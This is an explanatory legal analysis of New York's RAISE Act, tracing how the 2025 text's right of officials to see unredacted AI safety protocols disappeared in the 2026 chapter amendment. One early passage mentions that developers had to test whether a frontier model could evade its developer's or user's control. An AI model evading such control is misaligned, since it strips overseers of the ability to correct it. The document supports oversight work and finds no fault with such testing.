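# Regulator Access to Unredacted Safety Protocols under New York's RAISE Act

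## What the RAISE Act is and why it has two texts

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is a New York State safety law for companies that develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models. The largest of these companies must publish a document describing how they test and secure their models, though they may redact parts of it. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the Act, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025. On 27 March 2026 she signed a second bill, which repeals the entire first version and replaces it with a new one.

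The version that Hochul signed first (the 2025 text) gave state officials the right to request a developer's safety plan and get it with nothing removed except what federal law required. The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 (the 2026 text) requires a developer that redacts a document to keep the unredacted information for five years, but no clause expressly entitles an official to ask for it.

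### Frontier models, safety protocols and redactions

A frontier model is, loosely, one of the biggest general-purpose AI models, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude. Developers train such a model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Under both texts, a model qualifies only if its training takes more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A machine doing a billion billion operations a second would need a little over three years to get through that many. The count is a crude stand-in for what a model can do, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows how capable the finished model will be.

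The 2026 text, which the New York State Senate published as bill S8828, also requires the model to be general-purpose, with broad training data and a wide range of possible tasks. Its operation count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further rounds of training that shape how the model behaves), so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

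The developer's written plan has a different name in each text. It is a "safety and security protocol" in the 2025 text, which AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* reproduces in full. The plan had to describe how the developer would reduce the risk of "critical harm", meaning at least a hundred deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The harm had to come about either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model committing, with no meaningful human intervention, what would be a serious crime if a person did it. The plan also had to cover security against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and name the senior staff responsible for compliance.

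The most demanding part concerned testing. A developer had to explain in detail how it would test whether the model could evade the control of its developer or user, and whether someone could misuse the model, modify it, run it with more computing power, combine it with other software or use it to build another frontier model.

The 2026 counterpart is the "frontier AI framework", which covers much of the same ground under ten headings. These include the thresholds at which a developer treats a capability as dangerous, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of the developer's internal use of its models. The relevant harm is now "catastrophic risk", and the casualty threshold is lower, at more than fifty people killed or seriously injured in a single incident.

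Publishing some of this carries risks. If a company describes how it tests a model for help with biological weapons, and what the model got right, it may give readers some of the information needed to make one. A description of how the weights are secured is useful to anyone who wants to steal them. Developers also have a commercial reason for secrecy, since a good testing method can be worth copying. Under the 2025 text, a developer could redact its published protocol where necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or the privacy of employees and customers, or to withhold information controlled by state or federal law. The 2026 text allows redactions to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law.

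Under both texts, the developer decides, at least initially, what meets those grounds. A member of the public cannot tell whether a blacked-out paragraph hides a hazardous detail or a gap in the testing. The 2026 text partly addresses this problem by requiring the developer to describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. But the description is still the developer's own, and an official with the complete document could check it, which is why the right of access in the 2025 text mattered.

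### How a chapter amendment works

The second text exists because of a New York lawmaking custom that lets a governor who dislikes parts of a bill sign it and have it changed later, rather than veto it or accept it as it stands. *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), a guide by Reinvent Albany, a group that campaigns on state government, explains that the governor signs the bill in exchange for the legislature's agreement to pass another bill amending the same law, normally in the next session. That other bill is called a chapter amendment.

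In the guide's made-up example, the legislature votes to cut a campaign contribution limit from $18,000 to $2,000. The governor dislikes the new figure but wants to avoid the headlines that come with a veto, so she signs the bill. A few months later, the legislature passes a second bill setting the limit at $12,000. Until she signs that bill, the legal limit is $2,000.

The governor, the Assembly and the Senate must all agree to the deal, which they negotiate in private. As far as Reinvent Albany could tell, the deal is informal and not binding, though the group knew of no chapter amendment that anyone had stopped or vetoed. Some of these amendments correct a wrong cross-reference, while others replace the substance of what the legislature passed.

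The RAISE Act sits at the far end of that range. In her signing memorandum, Governor Hochul objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She then set out changes the legislature had accepted and closed with "On the basis of this agreement, I am pleased to sign this bill" (reprinted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported at the time that the agreement amounted to a rewrite based on a California law. Hochul therefore signed a bill containing an access right after she and the legislature had already agreed to rewrite its text.

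### The timeline

The first bill's steps below come from AGORA and PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*, and the second's from BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The information on the opening of registration comes from a governor's office release that SUNY republished as *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 March 2025 | Bores and co-sponsors introduce the bill in the Assembly as A6453; the Senate version is S6953 |
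| 12 June 2025 | The Senate passes the bill, 58 votes to 1 |
| 9 December 2025 | The bill goes to the governor |
| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs the 2025 text, which becomes chapter 699 of 2025 |
| 8 January 2026 | The chapter amendment goes to the Senate's Rules Committee as S8828 |
| 28 January 2026 | The Senate passes S8828 |
| 11 March 2026 | The Assembly passes S8828 |
| 19 March 2026 | Ninetieth day after the first signing, the original start date |
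| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs S8828, which becomes chapter 96 of 2026 |
| 10 November 2026 | Hochul announces a portal where large frontier developers can register |
| 1 January 2027 | The 2026 text takes effect |

The 2025 text was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, and that day came before Hochul had signed the replacement. On paper, the right of access was therefore in force for eight days in March 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act enters into force* lists the Act as in force from March 19. This seems to have had little practical effect, because both houses had already passed the replacement and an official who demanded a protocol that week would have been using a power that was due to end within days.

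The amendment then moved the start date, with immediate effect, to 1 January 2027 and set the repeal of the 2025 text for the same day. The natural reading is that the 2025 text takes effect and is repealed at the same moment, and that developers have no duties under either version in December 2026. Large frontier developers must still register by 1 January with DIGIT, the new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that administers the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

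### Who falls under each text

The 2025 text applied to a "large developer", meaning a company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. Besides meeting the 10^26-operation threshold, a frontier model had to have a final training run that cost more than $100 million at the average published prices for cloud computing in the United States.

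A model could also qualify through knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a large model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model if its computing cost more than $5 million. The company still had to meet the $100 million total, so the law covered a large laboratory's distilled models above $5 million but not a small firm's single $6 million model.

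The 2026 text drops the cost tests and the distillation branch. Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the revenue threshold is identical to California's. Only large frontier developers have to write and publish a frontier AI framework. Smaller ones have lighter duties, such as publishing a short report with each new model and reporting serious incidents.

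Two hypothetical companies show how differently the tests can classify a developer. The first is a start-up with $80 million in revenue that has spent $150 million training one model past the 10^26 line. Under the 2025 text, it would have been a large developer and would have had to give the state its protocol on request. Under the 2026 text, it is an ordinary frontier developer and does not have to write a framework. The second company belongs to a group with $2 billion in revenue and crossed the same line for $70 million. The 2025 text would not have covered it, but the 2026 text treats it as a large frontier developer. More companies should end up in that position as computing gets cheaper.

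Both texts apply only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State, and both exempt accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they are doing academic research. The 2026 text limits that exemption to institutions in New York and adds another for Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium.

### Why accounts of the Act disagree

Descriptions of the RAISE Act contradict each other, often because they describe different texts. The confusion began the day Hochul signed it. The sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), says the new law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The text Hochul signed had no such office, and its maximum for repeat violations was $30 million. The sponsors were describing the amendment,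 which nobody had yet introduced. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* reported the same amended terms.

Lawyers' summaries need the same care. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), dated 2 January, opens with a note saying that it covers the Act as the legislature had promised to amend it. Other pages have no such note. A second Digital Policy Alert entry, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, including transparency obligations*, combines the duties of the 2026 text with the start date of the 2025 text and calls the months in between a grace period. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives the effective date as 1 July 2027, which is six months too late, and lists audits as an obligation, although neither text requires one.

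A citation to the statute may not show which version a writer means, because both texts are article 44-B of the General Business Law and start at section 1420. Section 1422 covers penalties in the 2025 text and reports to the state in the 2026 text. Section 1421(1)(c) contained the right of access in the 2025 text, but in the 2026 text it covers applying mitigations to catastrophic risks. A claim that "the RAISE Act" lets officials see unredacted protocols can therefore have a citation that looks correct and still be wrong about the law that takes effect in January.

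## The 2025 right of access, clause by clause

The right of access takes up one sub-clause of the 2025 text, and what an official could have learned from it depends on the duties listed around it. Section 1421(1), reproduced in full in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), set out what a large developer had to do before deploying a frontier model. "Deploying" covered some of a company's own use of a model as well as its release to customers. The developer had to implement a safety and security protocol, keep an unredacted copy, publish a redacted version, let officials see the unredacted copy on request, record its tests and put safeguards in place.

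### Writing, keeping and publishing the protocol

Paragraph (a) required the developer to "implement" a written protocol, so a company whose staff ignored a well-drafted one would have broken the law. Nobody could have detected this from the protocol alone, even unredacted.

Paragraph (b) required the developer to keep an unredacted copy of its safety protocol, with the records and dates of any updates, for as long as it deployed a frontier model and for five years after that. A company that released its only frontier model in April 2026 and withdrew it in April 2028 would have had to keep the protocol until April 2033.

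The retention period for the protocol depends on the deployment of "a frontier model", while the period for test records in paragraph (d) depends on "the frontier model". Taken literally, a company that always has some frontier model on the market could never discard a protocol, but it could discard a retired model's test records after five years. The first version of the bill had "the" in both places, so the drafters may have changed it deliberately, perhaps because one protocol often covers several models in turn.

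The dated revisions could have been useful to an official. The developer had to review its protocol every year but had to republish it only if it made "material" modifications, and it made the first judgment about what was material. Smaller edits could go unpublished but had to be kept in the retained file, so an official with the whole file could work out what the protocol required on the day a model was released and what the developer changed afterwards.

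The first half of paragraph (c) required the developer to publish the redacted protocol "conspicuously" and send the same redacted copy to the attorney general, who enforced the Act, and to the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Officials therefore received nothing that was not also available to the public. The developer did not have to explain its redactions to anyone.

### What officials could ask for

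The second half, the access clause, required the developer to give officials access to the protocol on request, "with redactions only to the extent required by federal law". A developer could therefore redact the public copy on five grounds but the officials' copy on only one.

| Reason for redacting | Public copy | Officials' copy |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety, as far as the developer could reasonably predict the risk | Allowed | Not a ground |
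| Trade secrets | Allowed | Not a ground |
| Privacy of employees or customers | Allowed | Not a ground |
| Confidentiality that state or federal law requires | Allowed | Federal law only |
| Other state or federal controls on the information | Allowed | Only where federal law requires the redaction |

Developers could not redact the protocols they showed the state to protect public safety or trade secrets, the two grounds they would probably have relied on most. They also could not redact them to comply with a state confidentiality law or a private promise, such as a nondisclosure agreement with an outside testing firm.

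The only exception was narrow and covered redactions that federal law required. Classified information is the clearest example. If a company had tested its model against classified details of weapon design, with a federal agency's help, it could not have shown passages containing those details to a state lawyer who lacked the right clearance. It is less clear whether the exception covered information that federal law only regulates. Export rules restrict who may receive certain technical data, but they mainly concern foreign recipients, so a developer would have struggled to justify withholding such data from New York's attorney general. The developer would have decided first what to redact, and an official who disagreed would have had to go to court without having read the passage.

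The clause is less clear about who could make the request. It names the attorney general and the Division together, then adds "or the attorney general", so the same official appears twice. This is probably a drafting error. New York reprints a bill under a new letter each time its sponsors amend it, and the access clause in print A, as published by the New York State Senate, names "the division of homeland security and emergency services or the attorney general". Print A also sent redacted protocols and incident reports to the Division alone. In print B, which Hochul signed, the drafters added the attorney general before the Division in all of these places, but apparently forgot to delete the original mention from the access clause.

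The attorney general could have asked for the unredacted protocol on any reading of the clause. A strict reading, however, gave access only to both offices together or to the attorney general alone, so a reluctant developer could have argued that the Division had no right to ask by itself. Lawyers read the clause differently at the time. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) mentions only the attorney general as having access, while Davis Wright Tremaine lists both offices. A court would probably have treated the extra words as a drafting error and let either office ask, as in print A.

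The clause also set no deadline, so a company could have taken a day or several months to respond. Nor did it specify the form of access. The developer had to "transmit a copy" of the redacted protocol but only "grant" access to the full one, so a company worried about leaks could have offered a supervised reading at its own offices. That might have been enough for a quick check of one paragraph, but it would have been much less useful to an official who wanted to compare versions or get a virologist's opinion.

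The clause's main strength was that an official could ask for a protocol without giving a reason or suspecting that anyone had broken the law. The attorney general could have asked every large developer for its protocol at once, just to check whether the redactions were reasonable.

However, the Act set no confidentiality rules on how officials should store a full protocol, whom they could share it with or whether they could quote from it. New York's Freedom of Information Law, which lets anyone request state records, exempts trade secrets and material that could endanger someone's life or safety, so the protocol would not automatically have become public. But a company would have had to rely on officials to apply those exemptions properly and keep the file secure. This was a significant gap, because a protocol might describe how to protect a model's weights from theft.

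Two smaller gaps concern timing. Section 1421(1) lists all of its duties as things to do before deployment, but a request for access might arrive years later. Later requests seem to have counted, since the developer had to keep the protocol for five years after deployment ended. Old versions of the protocol also seem to be covered, since they are still protocols and the developer had to keep them. But the access clause doesn't repeat the words about updates and revisions, so a developer could have argued that it only had to show officials the current version.

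### Test records

A protocol describes how a company plans to test a model, while the records in paragraph (d) would show what happened in the tests. The developer had to record the specific tests and results "as and when reasonably possible", in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure, and keep the records for the life of the deployment plus five years. For a biological-weapons test, the records would presumably include the questions, the instructions to the model, any software it could use, the scoring rules and the scores. To repeat the test, an outsider would still have needed access to the model, which the Act gave outsiders no right to.

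The access clause referred only to the protocol, so any implied right to the test records depended partly on how a protocol was defined. The definition required a detailed description of the testing procedure, which would have let the attorney general see how the company meant to test. But it did not require any results, so a protocol could be complete without them.

The definition also required the protocol to "enable the large developer or third party to comply" with the Act. One could argue that an outside party would need the records for this, but the Act imposed no duties on third parties, so it is hard to tell what the phrase means. Print A had a clearer requirement in roughly the same place, that the protocol be specific enough for the developer or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. Even that wording concerned what went into the protocol and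 gave nobody a right to other documents.

The standard of detail is a better argument for access. There is little reason to make a company record its tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them if no third party will ever see the records. Under Print A, that third party may have been the auditor. Print A required an annual audit by an outside firm and gave the firm access to whatever unredacted materials the job required, so it could have read the test records. The legislature then dropped the audit but kept the requirement to record tests, so it is no longer obvious who would read the records.

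Print A also counts against the inference, though. Its drafters wrote one clause giving officials access to the protocol and a separate one for the auditor's report, but they never wrote one for test records. The most likely reading is that the attorney general could use the access clause to get test results only if the developer had put them in the protocol, and would have needed an investigation or a lawsuit to get the rest.

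The signed text also narrowed what the records had to include. Print A covered the tests used in "any assessment of the frontier model", whereas print B covered only assessments required by section 1421 or the developer's own protocol. This requirement could exclude tests that staff ran out of curiosity, which may be the ones that produce unexpected results.

Paragraph (e), the last in the list, required "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". The next subdivision banned a developer from deploying a model if doing so would create such a risk. The Act did not define "unreasonable", so a full protocol would have been useful evidence of which risks each company considered unreasonable.

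### A worked example

Suppose the 2025 text is in force and a developer's protocol contains a rule about biological weapons. The company gives volunteers without biology training a harmless exercise that imitates the steps of making a weapon. If volunteers who use the model complete more than 20 percent of the steps, the company will not release it. In the published copy, the company blacks out the 20 percent figure and the description of the steps, citing public safety and trade secrets. The public learns that a threshold exists but not whether it is strict or lax.

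When the attorney general asks for the full copy, the company must show the 20 percent figure, the description of the exercise and anything else it blacked out for safety, commercial secrecy or privacy. If one paragraph draws on classified information, the company may withhold only what federal law requires it to withhold, so it can't also hide the threshold next to that paragraph.

If the protocol contains the threshold but not the model's score, the attorney general learns what the company would consider too dangerous, but not whether the model got 3, 19 or 25 percent. If the dated revisions show that the company raised the threshold from 10 to 20 percent a week before the release, the attorney general has a good reason to ask about the score, and perhaps to open an investigation if the company won't answer.

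If the company refuses to show the protocol at all, the attorney general can sue under section 1422. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any subsequent one. The court can also declare that the company owes the state access, or issue an injunction requiring it. The injunction would probably matter more than the fine. A large developer has by definition spent more than $100 million on computing, so it might well pay $10 million to keep an embarrassing paragraph hidden, but a court order would be much harder to ignore.

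Section 1422 leaves open whether each refused request is a new violation, so a company that kept refusing might have committed one violation or many. The Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services cannot bring the case itself, and the Act gives private citizens no right to sue.

The company might instead hand over a supposedly full copy with the threshold deleted. Section 1421(5) prohibited developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents produced under the section, and the same penalties applied. The attorney general would first have to notice the omission, then prove that the company made it knowingly.

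### What changed between the prints

The bill went through three versions before it passed. According to Open States' *A 6453* (2025), the original Assembly version dates from 5 March 2025 and print A from 16 May. Open States' *S 6953* (2025) dates the Senate's print A to 3 June. Print B appeared in both houses on 9 June, three days before they passed it.

| | Assembly's first print, March 2025 | Senate's print A, June 2025 | Print B, as signed |
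|---|---|---|---|
| Who could request the full protocol | Attorney general | Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, or attorney general | The same two offices, in garbled wording |
| Redactions allowed against officials | None | Where federal law required them | Where federal law required them |
| Who received the redacted copy | Attorney general | The Division | Both |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | Yes | No |
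| Employee protections | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan due before a newcomer trained its first qualifying model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation of section 1421, then for later ones | 5%, then 15%, of computing cost | $10 million, then $30 million | $10 million, then $30 million |

The difference between the March print and Print A on redactions was probably smaller than it looks. The March print looks tougher because it entitled the attorney general to the "unredacted" protocol with no exception, while Print A's access clause has an exception for federal law. But the March print also had a general clause under which the Act gave way wherever federal law overrode it, and an exemption for products where the Act's duties would strictly conflict with a federal contract. Print A has neither of these provisions.

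The change in penalties mattered more for the biggest companies. For a developer that has spent $200 million on computing for its frontier models, the March print's maximums of 5 percent for a first violation and 15 percent for a later one equal the fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million. For a developer that has spent $2 billion, the March print would have allowed $100 million and $300 million. The fixed amounts are easier to apply, but they deter less as training budgets grow.

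The largest loss was the annual audit. A large developer would have had to hire an independent third party to check its compliance, report any violations, assess its internal controls and sign off on the results. The developer would then have had to publish the report with redactions and show officials a fuller copy on request. The audit would have taken place whether or not an official asked for it. Without it, the access clause was the only provision in the Act under which anyone outside the company could compare the full protocol with the published one.

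The employee clause would have supported the access right by protecting people, such as a protocol's writer, who could have told the attorney general which redactions to ask about. It barred developers and their contractors from preventing employees from taking concerns to the attorney general, or punishing them for doing so, if the employees had reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm. The protection applied even if the company was complying with the law, and it extended to contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. The penalty for a violation was up to $10,000 per employee, payable to the person who suffered the retaliation.

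MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) reports concerns about the audit's cost and effectiveness. It also quotes Bores, the Assembly sponsor, whose office believed that New York's Labor Law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct addressed by the employee clause. If he was right, the state lost less with that clause than with the audit, which had no such replacement.

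Some lawyers' descriptions of the signed Act still include provisions that were deleted. Davis Wright Tremaine lists the annual audit as a requirement and says the redacted report goes to the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. That matches print A, since the March print sent the report to the attorney general and print B had no audit. Kilpatrick makes the same mistake about the audit, and Best Law Firms' *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies* includes the deleted protections for employees who report risks.

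Hunton's summary from July 2025 correctly includes neither, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) confirms that the final Act omits both. Readers can tell the two versions apart by section 1422, which covers employees in print A and penalties in the text that Hochul signed.

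## What the 2026 amendment removed and kept

Governor Hochul and the bill's sponsors decided what would happen to the access clause in about ten days, apparently without discussing it in public. The bill reached Hochul on Tuesday 9 December 2025, and The American Prospect reported that she proposed her changes the same day. That gave them until 19 December to negotiate.

Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reported that Governor Hochul's draft chapter amendment crossed out the whole bill and replaced it with wording copied almost exactly from SB 53, the frontier AI law that California had enacted in September 2025. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) gave the same account, based on people who had read the draft. Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech*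 (2025) reported that the changes would remove key provisions the industry opposed.

### The negotiation

Legislators thought California's law was too weak. One person who had seen the draft complained in Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* that a law meant as a floor for AI regulation would "suddenly become the ceiling". Neither side changed its position for some days.

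Hochul had the stronger position. According to MultiState, she reportedly threatened to veto the bill if the legislature would not accept the California text, and a veto would have left the sponsors with no law. An override was unlikely, even though the Senate had passed the bill 58 to 1, because New York's legislature very rarely overrides a governor and was not due back in Albany until January.

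Senator Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press (2026) that he and his colleagues "felt a lot of pressure from the VC [venture capital] community". The Public Press also reports that a group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz spent more than $100,000 on digital ads in the weeks before Hochul's decision. Assemblymember Bores, who supported the bill, co-hosted an October fundraiser that brought in nearly $250,000 for Hochul's re-election campaign.

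Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes some changes the sponsors won to Hochul's draft. The draft gave companies 15 days to report a serious incident after establishing that one had happened. The final deal restored the 72-hour deadline and made a reasonable belief enough to trigger it. Companies must also describe "in detail" how they "handle" each risk, while the draft only required them to describe how they "approach" it. The sponsors also got a new state office with wider powers than its California counterpart. Davis Wright Tremaine mentions a report that Hochul wanted a flat $1 million fine, so the $3 million maximum for repeat violations looks like a compromise.

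Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, told Cybersecurity Law Report for *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that frameworks might look the same without the words "in detail." If he is wrong, companies will have to write more down, and they will probably also redact more.

In exchange, Hochul got California's structure and most of its wording. The sponsors gave up the test based on computing costs and the ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also accepted a 90 percent cut in the maximum fines and a narrower definition of a reportable incident. Gounardes's office wrote the 2025 text to make companies report stolen model weights before anyone got hurt. Under the 2026 text, a theft is reportable only if it results in death or injury. Gounardes told the Public Press that he could not persuade Hochul's office to drop California's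 approach and that he plans to try again.

Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) also lists the annual audit and the employee protections among the provisions the amendment removed, but they were already absent from print B of the bill.

### No stated reason for dropping access

Nobody involved seems to have explained publicly why the access clause was removed. The closest thing to an official explanation of the deal is Hochul's short signing memorandum. In it, she objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity" and listed what she and the legislature had agreed: frameworks with standardized criteria, incident reports within 72 hours, an allowance for incidents involving models that an outsider has modified, and a new office to receive the reports. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quote her description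 of these as "certain clarifications". She did not mention unredacted protocols or who could see them. According to the Public Press, the bill that followed was 455 lines long, more than twice the length of the law it replaced.

Other commentary offers little information about the access clause. Tech:NYC, an industry association that had lobbied for a bill closer to California's, welcomed the deal in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) as a way to reduce "patchwork policy" and give companies clearer expectations. Those are general reasons to copy California. Neither Route Fifty nor the Public Press lists the access clause among the sponsors' losses, and Morrison Foerster describes the Act's core transparency requirements as "largely intact".

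MultiState comes closest to noticing the change. It explains that the attorney general could have seen the unredacted protocol under the original Act, then reports that the new office will receive developers' safety reports instead. This could easily mislead readers into thinking that the right of access moved from one agency to the other. The 2026 text only requires developers to publish their frameworks, and they don't have to send the office even the redacted version. Under the rulemaking section, the office may later consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks.

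The simplest explanation is that nobody decided separately to remove the clause. Hochul's draft began with California's text, which gives officials no right to an unredacted framework on request. The sponsors would have had to ask for New York's clause to be restored, and they had other priorities. They may have asked and been refused, but no published account mentions it.

Hochul's complaint about specificity is a weak reason for deleting the access clause. The complaint could apply, since the clause set no deadline and garbled the list of agencies, but a few extra words would have fixed both problems.

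The findings in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* suggest a different idea of who the disclosures are for. The legislature calls mandatory disclosures necessary "to provide the government and the public with timely and accurate information". Under the 2026 text, the government and the public read the same redacted safety plans.

### The two texts compared

| | 2025 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
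| Document required | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework from large frontier developers, plus a transparency report from every frontier developer with each new model |
| Grounds for redaction | Public safety, trade secrets, employee or customer privacy, legally required confidentiality, other legal controls | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with federal or state law |
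| Explanation of redactions | None | Character and justification of each redaction, as far as the reasons for it allow |
| What the developer keeps | The full protocol, with dated revisions | "The unredacted information", if the developer redacted anything |
| How long | While a frontier model is deployed, plus five years | Five years, with no stated starting point |
| Access on request | Yes, with redactions only where federal law requires them | No provision |
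| Test records | Tests and results, in enough detail for others to repeat the procedure | No duty to keep them, though large frontier developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results |
| Agency that receives the plan | Attorney general and Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, in redacted form | None. DIGIT receives incident reports and internal-use summaries |

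The grounds for redaction are about as broad as before. The 2026 text names cybersecurity and national security, but a developer could already have redacted much of the same material under "public safety". Privacy is no longer a separate ground, so a company that wants to redact an employee's name must cite a privacy law or another ground.

The 2026 text also does not define "trade secret". Under the 2025 definition, the information had to have economic value because competitors didn't know it, and the company had to make reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Courts will now have to borrow a definition from elsewhere, which gives companies a little more room to argue that information qualifies.

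If a company redacts too much under the 2026 text, neither the public nor the attorney general can read the redacted passages, whereas the 2025 text let the attorney general read them. The effect could be large, and Marian Waldmann Agarwal, a partner at Morrison Foerster, told Cybersecurity Law Report that she expects companies to redact their frameworks more heavily than their transparency reports.

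The new duty to explain redactions is an improvement, but how much it helps will depend on how much detail companies choose to give. A company could probably satisfy the law by writing "We removed a numerical threshold to protect public safety." An explanation would be much more useful if it also said what kind of test the threshold belongs to, who chose it and why publishing it would be dangerous.

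A company that lied in its explanation could violate the 2026 text, which prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. Unlike the 2025 ban, the new one doesn't require the attorney general to prove that the company knew the statement was false, although it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It also no longer mentions omissions. The attorney general would still have trouble proving that an explanation was false without seeing the redacted text.

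### What developers have to keep

Under section 1421(5), a developer that redacts information in a published document must "retain the unredacted information for five years", but almost every part of this retention duty leaves some detail unspecified.

The phrase "unredacted information" presumably means the hidden material in its original form, though read literally it could mean the parts that the developer did not black out. It is also unclear whether the developer must keep the whole document or only the redacted passages. Davis Wright Tremaine first repeats the statute's wording in an article, then later in the same article advises companies to keep "unredacted versions of documents". That advice is sensible because isolated sentences and numbers would be hard to interpret, but a company that kept only the redacted passages would have a decent argument that it had complied.

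The text also doesn't say when the five years start. The most natural starting point is the date of redaction, which in practice is the date of publication. On this reading, if a company publishes a framework in January 2027 and relies on it for a model that stays in service until January 2031, it could discard the redacted passages in January 2032, a year after retiring the model. The 2025 text would have required it to keep the full protocol until at least January 2036. The regulator could argue that the five years should start when the company withdraws the framework, but nothing in the wording supports that.

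The duty applies only to information that a developer has redacted from a document it published to comply with section 1421. It will rarely matter for smaller frontier developers. Their transparency reports cover things like a model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, so they have little to redact.

Large frontier developers have to publish summaries of their risk assessments, so the summaries are covered if a developer redacts them. The limit excludes the full assessments, test questions, model answers and scores, unless the developer included them in the published document and then redacted them. The 2026 text has no equivalent of the old duty to keep test records, so a developer could delete the raw results once it had published its summary.

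Most companies probably won't do that. If the attorney general accuses a company of making a misleading statement about a model's risks, the old test records may be the best evidence that it acted reasonably. A company could also choose to promise in its framework to keep its test records. It would then have to keep them, because the 2026 text requires large frontier developers to comply with their own frameworks.

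The rule also gives companies a reason to put less in their frameworks. A company that includes a sensitive procedure in its framework and redacts it has to explain the redaction and keep the procedure for five years. It avoids both duties if it puts the procedure in an internal manual and describes it only in general terms in the framework. The requirement to describe things "in detail" limits this, but nobody yet knows how much detail is enough.

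The amendment also removed the requirement to keep a record of dated revisions. The 2026 text requires companies to publish material modifications within 30 days and justify them, which gives the public more information about big changes. It requires no record of small changes, and the company initially decides which changes are small.

Section 1427 lists the violations for which the attorney general can seek a fine, and failing to retain information is not one of them.

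### The hypothetical protocol under the 2026 text

Suppose the company from the earlier example publishes a frontier AI framework in January 2027 that includes its 20 percent limit on the biological-weapons exercise. It can redact the figure and the description of the steps, since public safety and trade secrets are still valid grounds. It now has to add a note about the redactions and keep the redacted material until January 2032.

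If the attorney general asks for the unredacted protocol, nothing in the 2026 text obliges the company to provide it. Unless the company volunteers the document or officials find another legal route, they can read only the public web page. From that page they can learn that there is a threshold and roughly why the company won't publish it, but they can't check whether the threshold is strict or whether the description of the test is too dangerous to publish.

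Officials do get some information about results that the access clause did not guarantee, because the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their findings when it releases a new model. The summary might be only a statement that the model stayed below the threshold for biological weapons. Without the threshold or the score, though, nobody outside the company can tell whether the model passed comfortably or narrowly, since a model that scored 3 percent and one that scored 19 percent could have identical summaries.

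Suppose the company raised the threshold from 10 to 20 percent a week before the release. This would probably be a material modification, so the company would have to publish the new framework with a justification within 30 days. By then, the model might have been available for three weeks. The company could also redact both figures, so readers might learn that the threshold had changed but not in which direction.

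The company would at least have to keep both numbers, because it redacted the first from the old framework and the second from the new one. If an official later found a way to demand them, the evidence of the change should still exist.

The company may not keep the score that long. If it never included the score in a published document, it can delete it whenever it likes. If it wrote "19 percent" in its transparency report and blacked it out, it would have to keep that figure for five years, so the more open company has a heavier duty to keep records.

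### Was the access clause ever in force?

The original start date of 19 March 2026 is correct because it falls 90 days after the signing (12 days in December, 31 in January, 28 in February and 19 in March). A state labor federation's *2025 End of Session Report* (2025) and Cybersecurity Law Report give the same date.

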